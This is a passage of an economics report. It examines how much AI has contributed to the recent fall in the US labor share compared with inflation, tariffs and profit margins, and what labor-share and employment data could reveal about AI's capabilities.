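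Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they expect different rates of AI progress. Two forecasters could therefore agree on when AI will reach half of all wages but differ by decades on when growth will reach 10 percent.

### How much has AI lowered the labor share?

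The BLS labor share reached its lowest level since 1947 as AI use was spreading, but most of the decline is much older. The share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960, according to Phillips, and since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent. By mid-2026 it was 52.8 percent, so at least nine of the 13 points lost since the peak were lost before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, as reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

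The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) describes a separate sharp fall in the labor share after the pandemic. AI could have contributed to this fall, which Scheid (2026) attributes to inflation and to rising productivity, due partly to AI.

Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, disagrees about productivity. He argues that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom (Roytburg, 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*). He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring after companies overhired during the pandemic, and capital spending. He thinks AI has so far brought more concentration among large firms instead.

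The productivity figures fit this account. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is about the postwar average and needs no special explanation. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6 percent for the third quarter alone, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a change.

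The model of Korinek and colleagues gives a rough estimate of AI's effect on the labor share. Their starting point for mid-2026 is that AI affects 14 percent of work by pay and that people use it for 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, so AI is involved in 1.4 percent of all work. Their equations imply that this has lowered the labor share by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points since 2024, depending on how much of it is outright automation. They call the 14 percent conservative, so the true effect could be larger. But the BLS labor share was 55.3 percent in early 2025, by the figures Scheid used, and has since fallen by about two points, even allowing for revisions. AI's direct effect on jobs probably explains less than half of that fall.

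Inflation is a better explanation for much of the rest. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, points out that the labor share falls when prices rise faster than pay, other things equal. If prices had risen by 2 percent instead of 4.7 percent in the year to the second quarter, and labor costs had grown at the same rate, the labor share would have fallen by 0.6 percent of its level instead of about 3 percent. This calculation somewhat overstates inflation's effect, because pay would probably have grown more slowly if inflation had been lower. Roytburg links the inflation to oil.

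Tariffs also affect the measured labor share. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, argues that the labor share, "when correctly measured", hasn't declined since ChatGPT's release, though he allows that AI's effects may be hidden in particular sectors or still to come. One of his corrections is for customs duties. Businesses collect the duties in their prices and pass them on to the government, so the duties raise measured output without being available for pay or profit. If new duties equal 1 percent of a sector's output, its labor share falls by about half a point. The correction is reasonable for measuring how workers and owners divide what is left.

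The AI boom can also lower the labor share without AI doing anyone's job. Nvidia's US profits, for example, are roughly 0.4 percent of GDI. If all of that were new income and none of it went to employees, it would lower employees' share of GDI by about 0.2 percentage points, even if the chips were never used.

### What a falling labor share can show

The same AI can lower the labor share by very different amounts. In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 12 percent of work and the labor share falls from 60 to 56 percent. Korinek and colleagues also tried a version with the same amount of AI use and the same savings, but with more automation, no new tasks for people and scarcer capital. In that version, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than it would be without AI, and total pay is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP without AI. The labor share is then (60 − 4.3) ÷ 107.2 = 52 percent.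 Someone who inferred AI's abilities from the labor share would think AI was about twice as advanced in the second case.

A steady or rising labor share also doesn't rule out very capable AI, because employers may not be using it yet, and better machines can raise the share.

A fall caused by automation shows that AI can do some paid work well enough for employers to buy it. This sets a minimum for AI's abilities, but only after analysts have ruled out inflation, tariffs and higher profit margins as the cause.

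The BLS measure of labor's share of income took more than 65 years to fall 13 percentage points from its peak. In the extreme scenario, it falls 15 points by 2030, with nearly all of the drop after 2027. A fall that fast would be hard to explain by anything except a major change in technology.

The pattern across occupations would be even more informative. Inflation and tariffs squeeze pay in many kinds of work, whereas in the extreme scenario wages fall below their no-AI level in cognitive occupations but rise well above it in others. Cognitive employment also falls by 21.5 percent from its mid-2026 level. Employment is a more reliable signal than pay, because employers may be slow to cut pay. In a version with very rigid wages, cognitive pay is 2.8 percent higher than without AI, even though cognitive employment has fallen by 28.5 percent.

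The evidence on employment is mixed so far. Karger and colleagues review a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed US occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but companies that adopted AI didn't account for them. Davis found that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged the rest of the US economy since late 2022, while wages in those sectors have not fallen. Either AI, if wages are rigid, or a hiring slowdown after the pandemic would produce this pattern.
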